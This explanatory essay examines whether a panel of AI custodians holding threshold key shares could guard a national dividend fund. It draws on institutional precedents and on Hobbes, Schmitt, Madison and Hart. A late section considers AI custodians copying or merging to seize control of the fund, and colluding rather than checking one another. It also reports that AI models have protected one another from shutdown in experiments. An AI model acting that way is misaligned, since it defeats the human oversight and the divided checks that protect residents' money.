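Small versions of an AI panel exist, although nobody has given one a custodian's powers. GenLayer is a blockchain project that uses language models to settle questions ordinary software cannot, such as whether a piece of work meets the terms of a contract. Its validators, the computers that approve transactions, can run different models. By the project's own account, one validator proposes an answer and the others vote on whether to accept it. A party that disagrees can appeal to a larger group.

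GenLayer has some of the features a dividend panel would need, including a way to decide when models word the same answer differently. But voting on a proposal is a weaker check than answering separately, because a validator that has seen a plausible answer may accept it even if it would have reached a different one alone. A dividend panel could avoid this by having every custodian commit to its own reading of the mandate before seeing anyone else's. Different operators may also choose the same model, in which case their extra votes would add little.

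Chainlink, which supplies outside data to blockchains, has run trials with financial institutions on a more limited task. Companies announce corporate actions, such as dividends, mergers and share splits, in documents that banks must turn into structured data. In the trials, several language models read each announcement, and the system accepted the data only if they agreed on it. The reports of favourable results come from Chainlink itself, which wants institutions to adopt the product.

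Agreement between models also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose one model misreads 5 percent of the announcements and a second misreads half of those same ones. If they give the same wrong answer for 60 percent of those shared errors, the rate that Kim and colleagues found, the system would accept wrong data for 1.5 percent of the announcements. An independent evaluation would need to compare the accepted data with what the companies did.

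The corporate-action trials are still relevant to a dividend because a panel would need many similar routine facts, such as how much income the fund's shares had produced. Someone can usually check the correct answer later. Deciding whether a new price index keeps an old promise is a different sort of task. Neither GenLayer nor Chainlink has shown that a group of models will refuse an unlawful order from a government that can shut down the computers they run on.

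### How much the cases can prove

News reports cover thefts and voided elections, not payments that arrive on time. Most of the keys hosted by the threshold-signing company Dfns have presumably never appeared in a report, and owners have little reason to describe attacks they stopped. The reported cases are therefore good evidence of how shared-key systems fail, but not of how often. Calculating a failure rate from Bybit and Drift would require knowing how many similar wallets survived a similar attack.

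The root key is the most visible success. Wessels and Arends, in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, described its latest replacement as having "gone smoothly and predictably", though they work for Verisign and ICANN. The key's sixteen years in use are still a short record, because even a system with a 17 percent chance of serious failure each year would have about a one in twenty chance of lasting that long without one.

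Human signers are also an uncertain guide to how AI custodians would perform. People lose keys, fall ill and need visas, whereas an AI system can keep a backup, read every line of an order and sign at any hour. But a thief could not have copied the officers and tested the copies in secret, and no software update could have changed the minds of all fourteen overnight. Their different countries and employers also gave them a kind of independence that seven AI systems trained on much the same text might lack.

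A dividend system could also face a different kind of opponent. North Korea attacked Bybit from abroad, using deception, to get money. A government that wanted to end a dividend could send police to the data centres in its territory, prosecute the operators, rewrite the law and try again after the next election. The United States could have done much of this to the root key, but chose to give up its formal role and let the ceremonies continue. No shared-key system has yet faced twenty years of attack from the state it was meant to constrain.

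## The record of institutions split between states or paralysed by vetoes

An arrangement to guard Chad's oil revenue was attacked by the state it was supposed to constrain, and it lasted less than ten years. It is the closest precedent for a guarded dividend because the money went to an account abroad, a panel had to approve the spending, and the government wanted to spend it on something else.

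### Chad's oil money in London

In the 1990s, Chad had oil but no coast to ship it from. According to Global Greengrants Fund (2008), ExxonMobil led a group of companies planning a pipeline through Cameroon and wanted the World Bank to take part before going ahead. The Bank wanted a guarantee that the money would help the poor, which Chad provided in a law of 11 January 1999. Inter Press Service reported that the law reserved most of the revenue for "priority sectors" such as health, education and rural development, and set aside 10 percent for the years after the oil ran out.

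The companies paid into an escrow account at Citibank in London, and that money could be spent only on agreed uses. But taxes on oil profits and other indirect revenue went straight to Chad's treasury, according to *Chad Backs Out of Pledge*.

An oversight college in Chad had to approve spending of the direct revenue. *Decree Number 240/PR/MEF/03* (2003), from Chad's Ministry of Finance and Economy, gave it nine members: a Supreme Court judge, a deputy, a senator, the head of the treasury, the national director of the regional central bank, and four people from charities, unions, human rights groups and religious bodies. Six members had to attend each meeting or send a proxy, and the chair broke ties. The four from outside the state could have prevented a meeting by staying away and sending no proxies.

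A boycott would not have blocked payments, however, because the government could treat silence as approval if the chair did not refuse a payment in writing within five working days. The rule kept money moving, which a dividend requires, but it applied to any payment the government requested. A ministry could also have sent the college more requests than its staff could read in five days. If the college and a ministry disagreed, Chad's Supreme Court made the final decision.

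On 29 December 2005 Chad's National Assembly amended the law. The World Bank (2005) pointed out the same day that the government had promised in its loan agreement not to materially weaken the law's protections. The amendments raised the share of revenue for general spending from 15 to 30 percent. They also added security to the priority sectors and abolished the fund for future generations, which held about $36 million, according to GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters*. The college could not block the amendments because its job was to apply the law.

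The Bank announced on 6 January 2006 that it would withhold new loans and suspend about $124 million already agreed, as the Bretton Woods Project reported in *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006). It also froze $125 million in the London account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chad's Oil Troubles*. President Idriss Déby signed the amendments the following week and called the Bank's response an attack on Chad's sovereignty. The freeze held back money for clinics as well as for soldiers, so it also punished the poor for their government's breach.

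By April rebels had reached the capital, and the government was threatening to stop oil production unless it got its money. The two sides came to an interim agreement on 26 April, according to a World Bank notice (2006). In a memorandum of 14 July Chad promised 70 percent of its revenues to priority programmes, but broke that promise too. In August 2008 the Bank's president, Robert Zoellick, urged Déby to repay the loan early and end the arrangement, as the Sudan Tribune reported. Chad repaid $65.7 million, and on 9 September the World Bank (2008) announced that it was withdrawing.

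The World Bank lost its leverage over Chad as the project succeeded. It could set conditions while the pipeline was still a plan, but once oil was flowing, the Bank was a creditor that the government could pay off. The final repayment was only about half of what the Bank had frozen in London two years earlier.

A review by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009), rated the outcome unsatisfactory, mainly because Chad's government had never made the programme its own. It also found that the priority sectors received more money than they would have without the Bank. The arrangement therefore helped while it lasted, but a household that had given up its wages would need a similar arrangement to last much longer.

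A custodian panel would fix one of the weaknesses in Chad's arrangement. Changing the payment rules would require the custodians' signatures, so a vote in parliament could not redirect money already in the fund. But if the dividend depended on a yearly tax on AI companies, a government could eventually end it by abolishing the tax, and the custodians could not prevent that. The trillion-dollar fund in the example is safer in this respect because it pays the dividend out of its own earnings.

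### Donors on the board in Tuvalu

The Tuvalu Trust Fund has had foreign governments on its board since 1987 without a comparable fight. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state of about ten thousand people, set it up by treaty with Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which supplied most of the original A$27 million. The founding governments appointed directors, and professional managers invested the money abroad. The fund keeps enough of its earnings to maintain the capital's value after inflation. The rest can go to Tuvalu's government, which spends it through its ordinary budget.

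Tuvalu wanted this arrangement, whereas Chad accepted its college to get a pipeline. The donors also gave grants instead of loans, so Tuvalu could not get rid of them by repaying a debt. They guarded the capital but did not approve each item of spending, so the government had less to resent.

Tuvalu's experience is only weak evidence about what happens in a conflict. The fund has never had to resist a government determined to break it up, and it pays Tuvalu's government rather than residents. Its three donors are also close allies. If they had hosted all seven custodians, they could have agreed to stop any payment.

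### Two claimants to the gold in London

*Why Venezuela can't access $4 billion in gold* (Padinger, 2026) reports that Venezuela deposited about 31 tonnes of gold at the Bank of England in 2008. The British government did not accept Nicolás Maduro's 2018 re-election as president, and in 2019 it recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó instead. Maduro and Guaidó each appointed a board for Venezuela's central bank, and both boards claimed the right to give instructions about the gold.

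The dispute reached the UK Supreme Court, which ruled in 2021 that British judges had to accept their own government's view of who was president. The government's foreign policy decision therefore settled much of the question of who controlled the bank account.

American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his deputy Delcy Rodríguez became acting president. In June two earthquakes killed thousands of people and caused damage equal to about 6 percent of the country's annual output. Rodríguez asked for Venezuela's gold in London to pay for reconstruction. In September the Bank of England said it could not act on instructions until a British court decided who controlled the account, as finanzen.at reported in *Venezuela’s $4B gold stash closer to leaving London* (2026). The Foreign Office said it was not a party to the case.

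Government and opposition negotiators discussed moving the gold to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Rodríguez's government would have legal control but could not sell it immediately. On 28 November the gold was still in London, worth about $3.6 billion, according to The Rio Times' *Caracas Says UK Official to Discuss Gold* (2026). The two sides planned to send a six-person joint commission to continue the talks.

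The bank has kept the gold safe for all seven years, but it has been no use to the people who needed it after the earthquakes. A dividend panel could end up in the same position after a coup or a disputed election. Suppose two rival parliaments each adopt new payment rules. Four custodians are in states that recognise one parliament and three are in states that recognise the other, so neither set of rules can get five signatures.

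Such a dispute need not stop existing payments. The Bank of England had to wait for new instructions, but a mandate can contain a standing order to pay the listed residents, which remains valid whoever is president. Custodians would then need to recognise a government only for changes to the rules. They would still depend on somebody's register of births and deaths, and whichever side held the capital city would probably control it.

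### Where to put the custodians

A limit of two custodians per state is not enough if allied states act together. An alliance whose members host three of the seven could end the dividend by ordering them to shut down, even if no state hosts more than one. The limit of two should therefore apply to alliances. The seven custodians would then have to be divided among at least four groups of states that would not act together, hosting two, two, two and one. Misusing the fund, which takes five custodians, would require three of those groups to cooperate.

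More generally, no alliance should host more than n − t custodians, so there must be at least n/(n − t) separate alliances, rounded up. The table also gives the number of alliances needed to keep payments going if any two might act together.

| Signatures required | Most that one alliance may host | Alliances needed | Alliances needed if two may act together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
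| 5 of 7 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 of 7 | 1 | 7 | impossible |
| 5 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 of 9 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

A map of where the hardware is located can be misleading, because a state can also stop a custodian by giving orders to its maker or chip supplier. A custodian in Brazil that ran an American company's model would lose its updates if the US government forbade them, so it should count towards both states' alliances. Because most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, a panel might not find four independent groups on this stricter count.

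The fund's assets also need to be spread out, since signatures can't release money that a hostile state has frozen. If four unaligned groups each held a quarter of the $1 trillion and one froze its part, $750 billion would remain. At a 5 percent annual return, that could pay the full $50 billion a year for about 28 years.

Over a century, states that were unaligned when the panel began may become allies. Britain and West Germany were in the same military alliance ten years after the Second World War. Allies can also come to trust each other less and change where they store their assets. Realtid's *Europa tar hem sitt guld* reports that the Dutch central bank moved 95 tonnes of gold from New York and Ottawa to London between March and August 2026, citing preparedness for a crisis. France sold 129 tonnes in New York and bought the same amount to store in Paris. The article links a wider return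 of gold reserves to the freezing of Russia's assets in 2022, which made the political risk of storing wealth abroad harder to ignore.

Suppose each pair of the four groups has a 1 percent chance per year of becoming allies. With six pairs, the chance that at least one alliance forms within twenty years is 70 percent. Any two groups together host at least three custodians, so the first alliance breaks the placement rule.

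By then it may be too late to move a custodian, because a move takes five signatures and the new allies could withhold three. A panel spread over seven unaligned groups would have some warning, since the first alliance would bring only two custodians together and the panel could move one before a third state joined. The mandate should therefore order a move while the rule still has a margin, for example as soon as states hosting two custodians sign a defence treaty with each other.

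### Bodies that ran out of members

A panel can also stop working because nobody replaces its members. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) was the final court for trade disputes between states. It had seven seats and needed three judges to hear an appeal. WTO members fill those seats by consensus, so any member can block an appointment. The United States did so repeatedly, and when two judges' terms ended in December 2019, only one judge remained.

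The seats on the WTO's Appellate Body are still empty. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling them, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused, arguing that the judges had created obligations no member had agreed to. It had listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 at an earlier meeting. The 132 members made up about four-fifths of the WTO, but one refusal was enough to block the proposal.

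A state that loses a case before a WTO panel can now appeal to a court that cannot sit, which stops the ruling from taking effect. States had done this 25 times by September 2026, including four in the previous year, according to a WTO official in the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). A dividend mandate would have the same flaw if any objection suspended a payment until the custodians had ruled on it. A government could then disable the custodians and object every month.

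The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reported that the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, called it a "myth" that the dispute system no longer works. Members had brought 55 new cases since the paralysis began, and many losing states choose not to appeal. Their restraint makes sense because they will need other states to accept rulings later. A government trying to end a dividend would have less reason for such restraint.

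The US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats and needs four members to act. CBS News reported in *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026) that one Republican resigned in January 2025 to work for the vice-president, President Trump removed a Democrat a few weeks later, and a second Republican left by the end of April. A third Republican resigned in October, leaving two commissioners.

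In the year before it lost its quorum, the commission closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. It has closed none since, and its backlog doubled in a year to 307. According to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*, by December 2026 95 cases were close to the five-year limit, after which the commission can no longer seek penalties in court.

It is not clear that anyone set out to disable the commission. Trump nominated two Republicans in February 2026, but eight months later the Senate had still not held a hearing on either. Only the commission's decisions stopped. The staff continued the work that the law had already specified and that takes no vote, such as collecting and publishing campaigns' financial reports.

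A second body, the Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections, lost its members faster. Trump dismissed the remaining members in July 2026, as Votebeat reported in *Trump fires all Election Assistance Commission members, leaving agency unable to act* (2026). Days earlier, the Supreme Court had overturned decades of precedent and allowed presidents to remove the heads of independent agencies. It remained unclear whether that ruling covers bipartisan election bodies.

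An easy way for a government to repeal a dividend in effect is to block the replacement of its custodians. Suppose each of seven custodians needs replacing every ten years and the dates are evenly spread, so that one falls due about every 17 months. A government that blocked every replacement would reduce the panel to four members in a little over four years. It might refuse permits for data centres, withhold chips or keep finding fault with candidates. The government can blame someone else for each delay, whereas an open repeal needs a majority and usually a constitutional amendment, and gives opponents a date on which to protest.

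The United States complained that the Appellate Body's judges had exceeded their powers. If they had, WTO members had few other ways to correct them, because reversing a ruling also took a consensus. If a dividend panel had no lawful procedure for correcting its mistakes, even honest opponents would have a reason to withhold what it needs to operate.

### Payments that continue by default

A default rule that keeps residents paid during a deadlock is the most direct remedy. American Social Security pensions, for example, continue during government shutdowns because a permanent law authorises them.

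How the payment is set matters if the deadlock lasts. A payment fixed in money would lose 22 percent of its buying power in ten years at 2.5 percent inflation. A payment linked to prices would avoid this, but it could empty the fund after a crash. Paying a fixed share of the fund's value can never empty it, but payments would fall whenever the market did. Averaging the value over five years would make those falls more gradual. If the fund lost half its value and stayed there, the payment would fall by a tenth of its original level each year for five years, giving people some time to adjust.

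Any default payment gives power to whoever prefers it. If the default is low, a government that wants a smaller dividend can get one by causing a deadlock. If it is high, recipients and their allies have little reason to agree to a justified cut. The default should therefore stay close to what the panel would probably have decided.

A hostile government could also exploit the list of recipients. If births add about 1 percent to the population each year and a deadlock freezes the list, roughly a tenth of residents will have never received a payment after ten years. The default rule during a deadlock would need to admit children with a valid birth certificate, which gives power to the registry.

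The banks that carry out the default also gain power. The government could order them to stop, so several banks in different alliances should hold the standing instruction. Payment orders signed in advance would serve much of the same purpose, but only until the last one was sent.

### Reserve custodians

The WTO has something like a reserve panel. In 2020 a group of members agreed to send their appeals to arbitrators for as long as the Appellate Body could not sit. The arrangement had 61 members by March 2026 and had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The low number understates its value, because members also promise one another not to appeal to the empty Appellate Body. But the arrangement binds only states that have joined, so it can't end the obstruction without the consent of the United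 States, which is the obstructing party and has not joined.

Reserve custodians face a similar difficulty with their key shares. Five current custodians must cooperate to create shares for new ones, so a panel with fewer than five available cannot add any. The reserves must therefore hold working shares from the start. But adding two such reserves makes the panel 5-of-9. If each custodian is unavailable 5 percent of the time, the chance that too few are available falls from 0.38 percent to 33 in a million. The yearly chance that enough custodians are corrupt to misuse the fund rises from 6 to 33 in a million, assuming as before that each has a 5 percent risk of corruption, independent of the others.

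The paying bank could limit the added risk by ignoring the reserves' signatures until a vacancy occurs, but whoever certified the vacancy could then decide which custodians count. A hostile government that had secretly corrupted the two reserves would have a reason to disable two honest custodians so that the reserves replaced them. Choosing each replacement at random from a larger pool would make this plan less reliable. Each reserve should also count under the placement rule from the day it receives its share.

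### A tie-breaker

Chad's college gave its chair a casting vote. The equivalent on the custodian panel would be an official who could supply one missing signature when four custodians agreed. If failures are independent, this would allow about 95 percent of the payments that the panel would otherwise miss, because it is usually only one signature short. It would not help much after a war or a long campaign to starve the panel, when several signatures could be missing. The Federal Election Commission, for example, has two members left and needs four to act, so a casting vote would not be enough.

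The tie-breaking official would become the most valuable member to capture. Four corrupt custodians could misuse the fund with the official's help, and a government that had already stopped three custodians could block the payment by controlling the official too. The official would be much less dangerous if they could sign only an unchanged monthly payment. They should also have no power to refuse a payment that already has five signatures.

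### A court's instruction

A court could order the bank to pay without the custodians' signatures, which is the best remedy if too many keys are lost. Judges can also hear evidence and explain their decisions, which someone with a casting vote doesn't have to do.

The power goes to the judges and whoever appoints them. A hostile government could fill the court with its supporters and ask it to declare that the custodians had failed. If the court sits abroad, its government's foreign policy may limit what it can decide, as the British courts found in the Venezuelan case. That litigation has also continued past the end of two Venezuelan presidencies without releasing the gold, which is far too slow for a household waiting for this month's money.

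A safer mandate would require two of three courts, in different alliances, to agree before anyone could use the fund without the custodians. It would require the bank to keep paying while the courts deliberated. The government could still delay the case, but it would no longer save money by doing so.

### Expiry and renewal

Fixed terms would remove a bad custodian without anyone having to prove a fault. But they would also give power to whoever must approve the successor, and a hostile government could leave the post empty by withholding approval. The United States emptied the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking new appointments as the judges' fixed terms expired.

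American law softens this by letting some commissioners stay on after their terms end. A member of the Federal Communications Commission whose term has expired can continue through the end of 2027, according to Keith (2026), in *Wyden*. Such members can still be dismissed. The Democrat whom Trump removed from the election commission was also serving past the end of her term. Letting AI custodians stay on would create a different problem, because a faulty one could remain for as long as two colleagues helped it block a successor. The mandate could let a custodian past its term sign ordinary payments but not rule changes, and require at least one successor from a pre-approved list to take over by a fixed date.

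An expiry date for the whole mandate would be riskier. It would give each generation a chance to reconsider the dividend, but the government could delay the renewal vote until the mandate lapsed. The mandate should therefore renew automatically unless the people vote to end it.

A mandate can also make refusals expire. Three custodians that block a payment might have to repeat their objection every month and publish their reasons. This would expose careless vetoes, but custodians determined to block the payment could probably keep doing so. The United States has repeatedly had to defend blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, and after 102 refusals the seats are still vacant.

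### A popular vote

Residents could break a deadlock themselves. They have the strongest claim to decide, and there are too many of them to bribe in secret. They may also protect the dividend better than their representatives do. In 1999 more than four-fifths of Alaskan voters rejected a plan to let the legislature spend part of the Permanent Fund's earnings on government.

But voters can damage the fund too. If the example country had 50 million residents, its $50 billion dividend would pay each of them $1,000 a year. Dividing up the fund's trillion dollars would give each of them $20,000 at once, and people deep in debt or late in life might reasonably prefer that. Residents not yet born would have no vote. A ballot held to break a deadlock should therefore not include the option of paying out the fund's principal.

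A vote also gives power to whoever writes the question, runs the count and decides who may take part. A hostile government could paralyse three custodians, wait for residents to miss a few payments, and then offer a smaller dividend as the only way to get any money. The mandate can make this harder by setting the questions in advance and requiring payments to continue during the campaign. It could also require observers from several alliances, although a government that controls the police can keep them out.

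### Combining the remedies

The remedies cover different failures, so a designer would probably want several. A default handles the first missed decision, reserves replace lost machines, courts deal with lost keys and rival claims, and a vote can settle whether the promise should change. But each remedy is also another way to bypass the panel. If a hostile government had an independent 10 percent chance of capturing each of the six remedies, it would have a 47 percent chance of capturing at least one.

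The designer can limit the damage by restricting what most of these bodies can do. Someone who wants to stop an existing payment would gain little by capturing a reserve, a tie-breaker or a court that can only continue it. The power to change the rules could then stay with the custodians and, if they remained deadlocked, pass to a popular vote after a long delay. Whether that would make the voters or the vote's organisers sovereign is a question for political theory. During the deadlock, no one could cut the dividend quickly in a crisis, which is another reason for a default payment that falls when the fund does.

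## Political theory: whether divided custodians become a new sovereign

Suppose a parliament votes by a large majority to halve the dividend, and the custodians keep paying the full amount. They have then overruled the parliament, at least on this subject. Political theorists have long disagreed about whether a body that can do this must be the real ruler, and whether it matters that the body has several members.

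### The case that division changes nothing

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a civil war between England's king and its Parliament. In *Leviathan. The Second Part* (1999 edition), he argued that people can escape violence only by handing all their power to one man or one assembly. He counted an assembly as a single ruler because it turns many wills into one "by plurality of voices", that is, by counting votes. By this standard, seven custodians that need five signatures to make a decision are one ruler, regardless of who built them or where their machines are.

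Hobbes also thought that some powers belong together, including judging disputes, commanding the army and raising money, because a ruler who gives away the power to raise money, for example, cannot pay the army. He blamed the civil war on the belief that such powers were divided between the King, the Lords and the Commons. "Powers divided mutually destroy each other", he wrote in a later chapter, *Of Those Things that Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution* (2021 edition). Putting a judge above the sovereign doesn't help either, because the judge becomes the new sovereign and needs another judge, and so on.

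If parliament can overrule the custodians, seven of them protect the dividend from parliament no better than one would. If it cannot, the custodians are sovereign over the dividend. If each side claims the last word and neither gives way, the police and the army will decide by choosing whom to obey. Foreign governments may also intervene. Hobbes noted that states like to support anyone who holds a neighbouring ruler to an inconvenient promise, as the French supported the English barons against King John. A panel with custodians in several foreign states would give each of those governments a similar opportunity.

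The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt proposed a different test in his 1922 book *Political Theology*. By late 1933 he had sided with the Nazis, and he later defended Hitler's killings of political opponents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*. Theorists who reject his politics still discuss his definition: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." An exception is a crisis too severe for the ordinary rules. No constitution can list every future crisis and the measures it will need, so it can at most name who may act. If nobody can check that person, that person is the sovereign. Schmitt defines sovereignty as a monopoly on the final decision, not on force, so even a panel with no police could be sovereign.

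If the country were invaded, the government might want to spend the fund's trillion dollars on defence, but the mandate forbids touching the principal. If the custodians' refusal is final, they have decided that the promised dividend matters more than the state's survival. But if parliament can suspend the mandate by declaring an emergency, a government that only wants to cut the dividend will declare one too.

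The mandate could limit what either side decides. For example, it might let Parliament cut payments by up to a quarter, for up to six months in any year, without the custodians' consent. Parliament could then take at most an eighth of the annual dividend, or $6.25 billion out of $50 billion. Schmitt conceded that time limits, mutual control and lists of permitted measures make the question of sovereignty less important, but denied that they remove it. An invasion could cost far more than $6.25 billion, and somebody would then have to decide whether to break the limit.

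Defenders of the panel would probably reply that it only guards a rule that others made. Schmitt's contemporary Kurt Wolzendorff described the state as the law's "guardian, not master" and also as its ultimate guarantor. But Schmitt thought that a guarantor with the final say was already close to being a master.

### The case that division works

In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), James Madison defended the division of power in the proposed United States Constitution. He thought elections were the main control on a government, but it also needed "auxiliary precautions". Each branch should have a will of its own and as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and its officials should have the legal means and personal motives to resist the other branches. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. If this works, no higher authority is needed to control the branches,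 because officials who try to take too much power are resisted by others who would lose some of theirs.

The English settlement of 1688 and 1689 is evidence that even control over money can be divided. Free Systems' essay *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) retells Douglass North and Barry Weingast's account of it. Before 1688 the Crown often broke the terms of its loans, so lenders charged it higher interest. Afterwards it needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or loan terms. Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a king who cheated, and it had promised to fund the state if he kept his word, so both sides had reasons to keep the bargain. Borrowing became easier, and the state held together, although Hobbes's theory predicted that it would dissolve.

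A follower of Hobbes could reply that power did not stay divided between the Crown and Parliament. Parliament began as a check on the Crown's finances and ended up as the sovereign. A panel that starts by protecting one payment could also become sovereign.

Madison's argument is also a stronger case for separating the panel from the bank, the civil registry and the courts than for dividing the panel into seven, because his branches do different jobs while the custodians all do the same one. The closest parallel in his essay to a divided panel is the legislature, which he wanted to split into two chambers chosen in different ways.

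In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked the other half of Hobbes's case, the claim that a limit on power needs a more powerful person behind it. Hart was arguing against the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who defined law as the commands of a sovereign, a person or body that most people habitually obey and that habitually obeys nobody else. Under this definition, no law could limit the sovereign, since nobody could command it.

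Hart pointed out that when a king dies, his successor's first order is already law, although nobody has yet formed a habit of obeying him. The new king's authority must therefore come from a rule of succession, not from habits of obedience. Hart then argued that the same kind of rule can limit a legislature's power. A constitution can protect the dividend by giving parliament no power to abolish it, without commanding parliament to do anything. A bill to abolish it would then be void, much as a will without enough witnesses is void. Austin had suggested that where a legislature is limited, the voters are the real sovereign. Hart replied that the voters also act under rules, which determine who may vote and how to count the result. These rules ultimately depend on judges and other officials accepting them in practice.

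This answers Hobbes's argument about an endless series of judges, because the series can stop at a shared practice instead of a supreme commander. A similar reply works against Schmitt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that legal systems contain rules about who may decide as well as what to decide, and that in many democracies nobody could successfully suspend all of the law. Such countries may be badly prepared for an extreme emergency, but they clearly have legal orders.

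Hart's argument shows that both a parliament and a panel can be legally limited, but not that officials will keep accepting the limits when the money runs short. If the police, the banks and the courts all start obeying the panel in every dispute, their practice will have made it supreme, whatever the mandate provides.

### Officials that can copy themselves

Madison designed his scheme for people. A senator has one body, one career and one memory, and cannot secretly become a judge as well. To gain much power, a person needs help from others, who may refuse, demand a share or inform on the plot. An AI system can copy itself, share its memories with other copies and work in many places at once, and two systems might even merge. According to this objection, counting custodians is meaningless because seven custodians with separate wills could later become one.

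If three of the example panel's seven custodians merged, the resulting system could stop every payment by itself and would need only two others to misuse the fund. If five merged, the resulting system could misuse the fund alone.

Copying alone is less dangerous to the panel, because a custodian that makes a thousand copies of itself still has one key share. The copies would matter more outside the panel. If the constitutional court used the same model to summarise cases, the civil registry used it to verify births, and the bank used it to screen orders, one system would be working inside the panel and inside every institution that is supposed to check the panel. The mandate could forbid those institutions to use any model that serves as a custodian. With seven makers already on the panel, they would need an eighth maker or human staff.

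The copies might also not stay united. Copies that do different work have different experiences and may begin to judge cases differently. Keeping them synchronised takes constant communication, which inspectors could look for and which would spread any corruption from one copy to the rest. But nobody has shown how far the copies of a capable system would drift apart over decades, and periodic resets would keep them alike.

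Another reply is that AI systems would watch each other because none would want a rival to dominate it. This applies Madison's idea that ambition can check ambition, and it depends on what the systems want. A custodian that cares only about its task has no ambition to set against another's. Two custodians that want power might prefer to share it rather than fight over it, and in experiments AI models have already protected one another from shutdown.

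People coordinate across offices too, most obviously through political parties. Governments with divided powers often survive this because parties lose elections and their members quarrel. The objection from copying therefore rests partly on a difference of degree, but that difference is large because party members do not share a memory.

The objection applies most strongly to a panel that relies on rivalry between its members, and much less to limits enforced from outside the panel. A bank that releases no more than one month's payout will refuse a larger order whether it comes from five custodians or from one system with five shares. A designer who takes copying seriously should rely more on such outside limits and treat custodians that share a memory as a single custodian.

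### Four questions to ask of any panel

The theorists disagree less about particular arrangements than about the word "sovereign", so it helps to ask what a given panel can actually do.

If the custodians have the last word on what the mandate means, they could read a promise of "constant purchasing power" as permission to double the dividend, while parliament could use the same authority to cut the payment to one dollar. The usual compromise is to let a court decide. Hart compared a judge to the scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but there is still a rule about what counts as a goal, and the scorer can get it wrong. If the scorer could count whatever he liked, the players would be playing a different game. Having the final say on a rule therefore gives someone less power than being able to set its content, as long as other people know the rule well enough to notice when a ruling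 is absurd.

Checking the custodians is harder if they are much cleverer than the people watching them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. Better inspection tools might fix the first problem but not the second. Rost argues that ordinary checks on expert bodies, such as central banks, work separately, so a secretive bank may still have to answer to legislators who can replace its leaders. If the overseers can no longer judge the expert's work, several of these checks fail together. A dividend is easier to oversee than most tasks because any resident can tell whether this month's money arrived, but a ruling on a new price index is harder to judge. The mandate could make such a ruling void unless the custodians give reasons that a human court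 can follow and accept.

Courts can also be a weak defence against a government that has force on its side. In the last years of Germany's Weimar Republic, Schmitt wanted the president to be the guardian of the constitution, while the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen favoured a constitutional court. *Dispute over the Guardian of the Constitution* (Górnisiewicz, 2021) reconstructs their disagreement. In 1932 the national government used emergency powers to take over the government of Prussia, the largest German state. The court accepted the takeover as a short-term measure but ruled that the national government could not displace a state government permanently. This compromise satisfied neither Schmitt nor Kelsen, according to New Rambler Review's *Guarding the Guardians*. Hitler became chancellor about three months after the ruling. A court protecting a dividend might similarly allow a "temporary"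 suspension.

Hobbes held that an elected king was sovereign if nobody else could choose his successor, but that if a known assembly could, the assembly had been sovereign all along. By this test, custodians that fill their own vacancies by five signatures would be sovereign. It would be safer for a court to decide whether a custodian is faulty and for a separate commission to choose its successor, with neither body able to receive any of the fund's money. Resharing the key needs five cooperating custodians, so the bank must also be able to accept a new key if they refuse. That lets the court and the commission, acting together, bypass the panel, but some such route has to exist if the custodians are not to be permanent.

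Makers can also change the membership less visibly, by retraining a custodian, which in effect appoints a new one. Free Systems objects that an AI company's published constitution for its model does not restrain the company, because the company writes, interprets and enforces the document and can rewrite it at any time. The mandate should therefore require the commission's approval for any major update.

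Residents should have some say in who sits on the commission. Hobbes observed that the Roman people governed themselves as a democracy but ruled Judea, which had no vote in Rome, as a monarch. A commission chosen by foreign companies and host states would have a similar relationship with the people it paid.

**What can the panel compel, beyond releasing its own funds?** *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as centres of power alongside people, states and companies. It distinguishes economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over the stories they believe), authoritative and physical power. A panel that only pays has economic power. If it also decides who counts as a resident, it has some authoritative power, because it helps decide who belongs to the country. Even a panel with few legal powers could compel a great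 deal by threatening to withhold people's income, so the default rule for missed decisions affects sovereignty as well as reliability.

A legal right to dismiss the panel is worth little if the custodians themselves must certify that the vote was valid. Someone else has to certify it, and the bank then has to stop accepting the dismissed custodians' signatures, or the panel could keep control of the money after losing the vote.

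### A panel that pays and a panel that governs

Whether divided custodians become a new sovereign depends heavily on their power to compel, as a comparison of two designs shows. Both have seven custodians, a $1 trillion fund and a threshold of five, and both give a court final say on the mandate and let voters dismiss the panel. The first panel can only release a payment that a formula fixes at 5 percent of the fund's value. The second guarantees $50 billion a year. It can seize tax revenue if the fund falls short, and it can punish officials who obstruct the dividend.

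| Event | Panel that only pays | Panel that also taxes and punishes |
|---|---|---|
| The fund loses half its value | The dividend falls to $25 billion | The panel pays $25 billion from the fund and takes $25 billion from taxes |
| Parliament taxes the dividend at 50 percent | Residents keep half | The panel seizes the money back |
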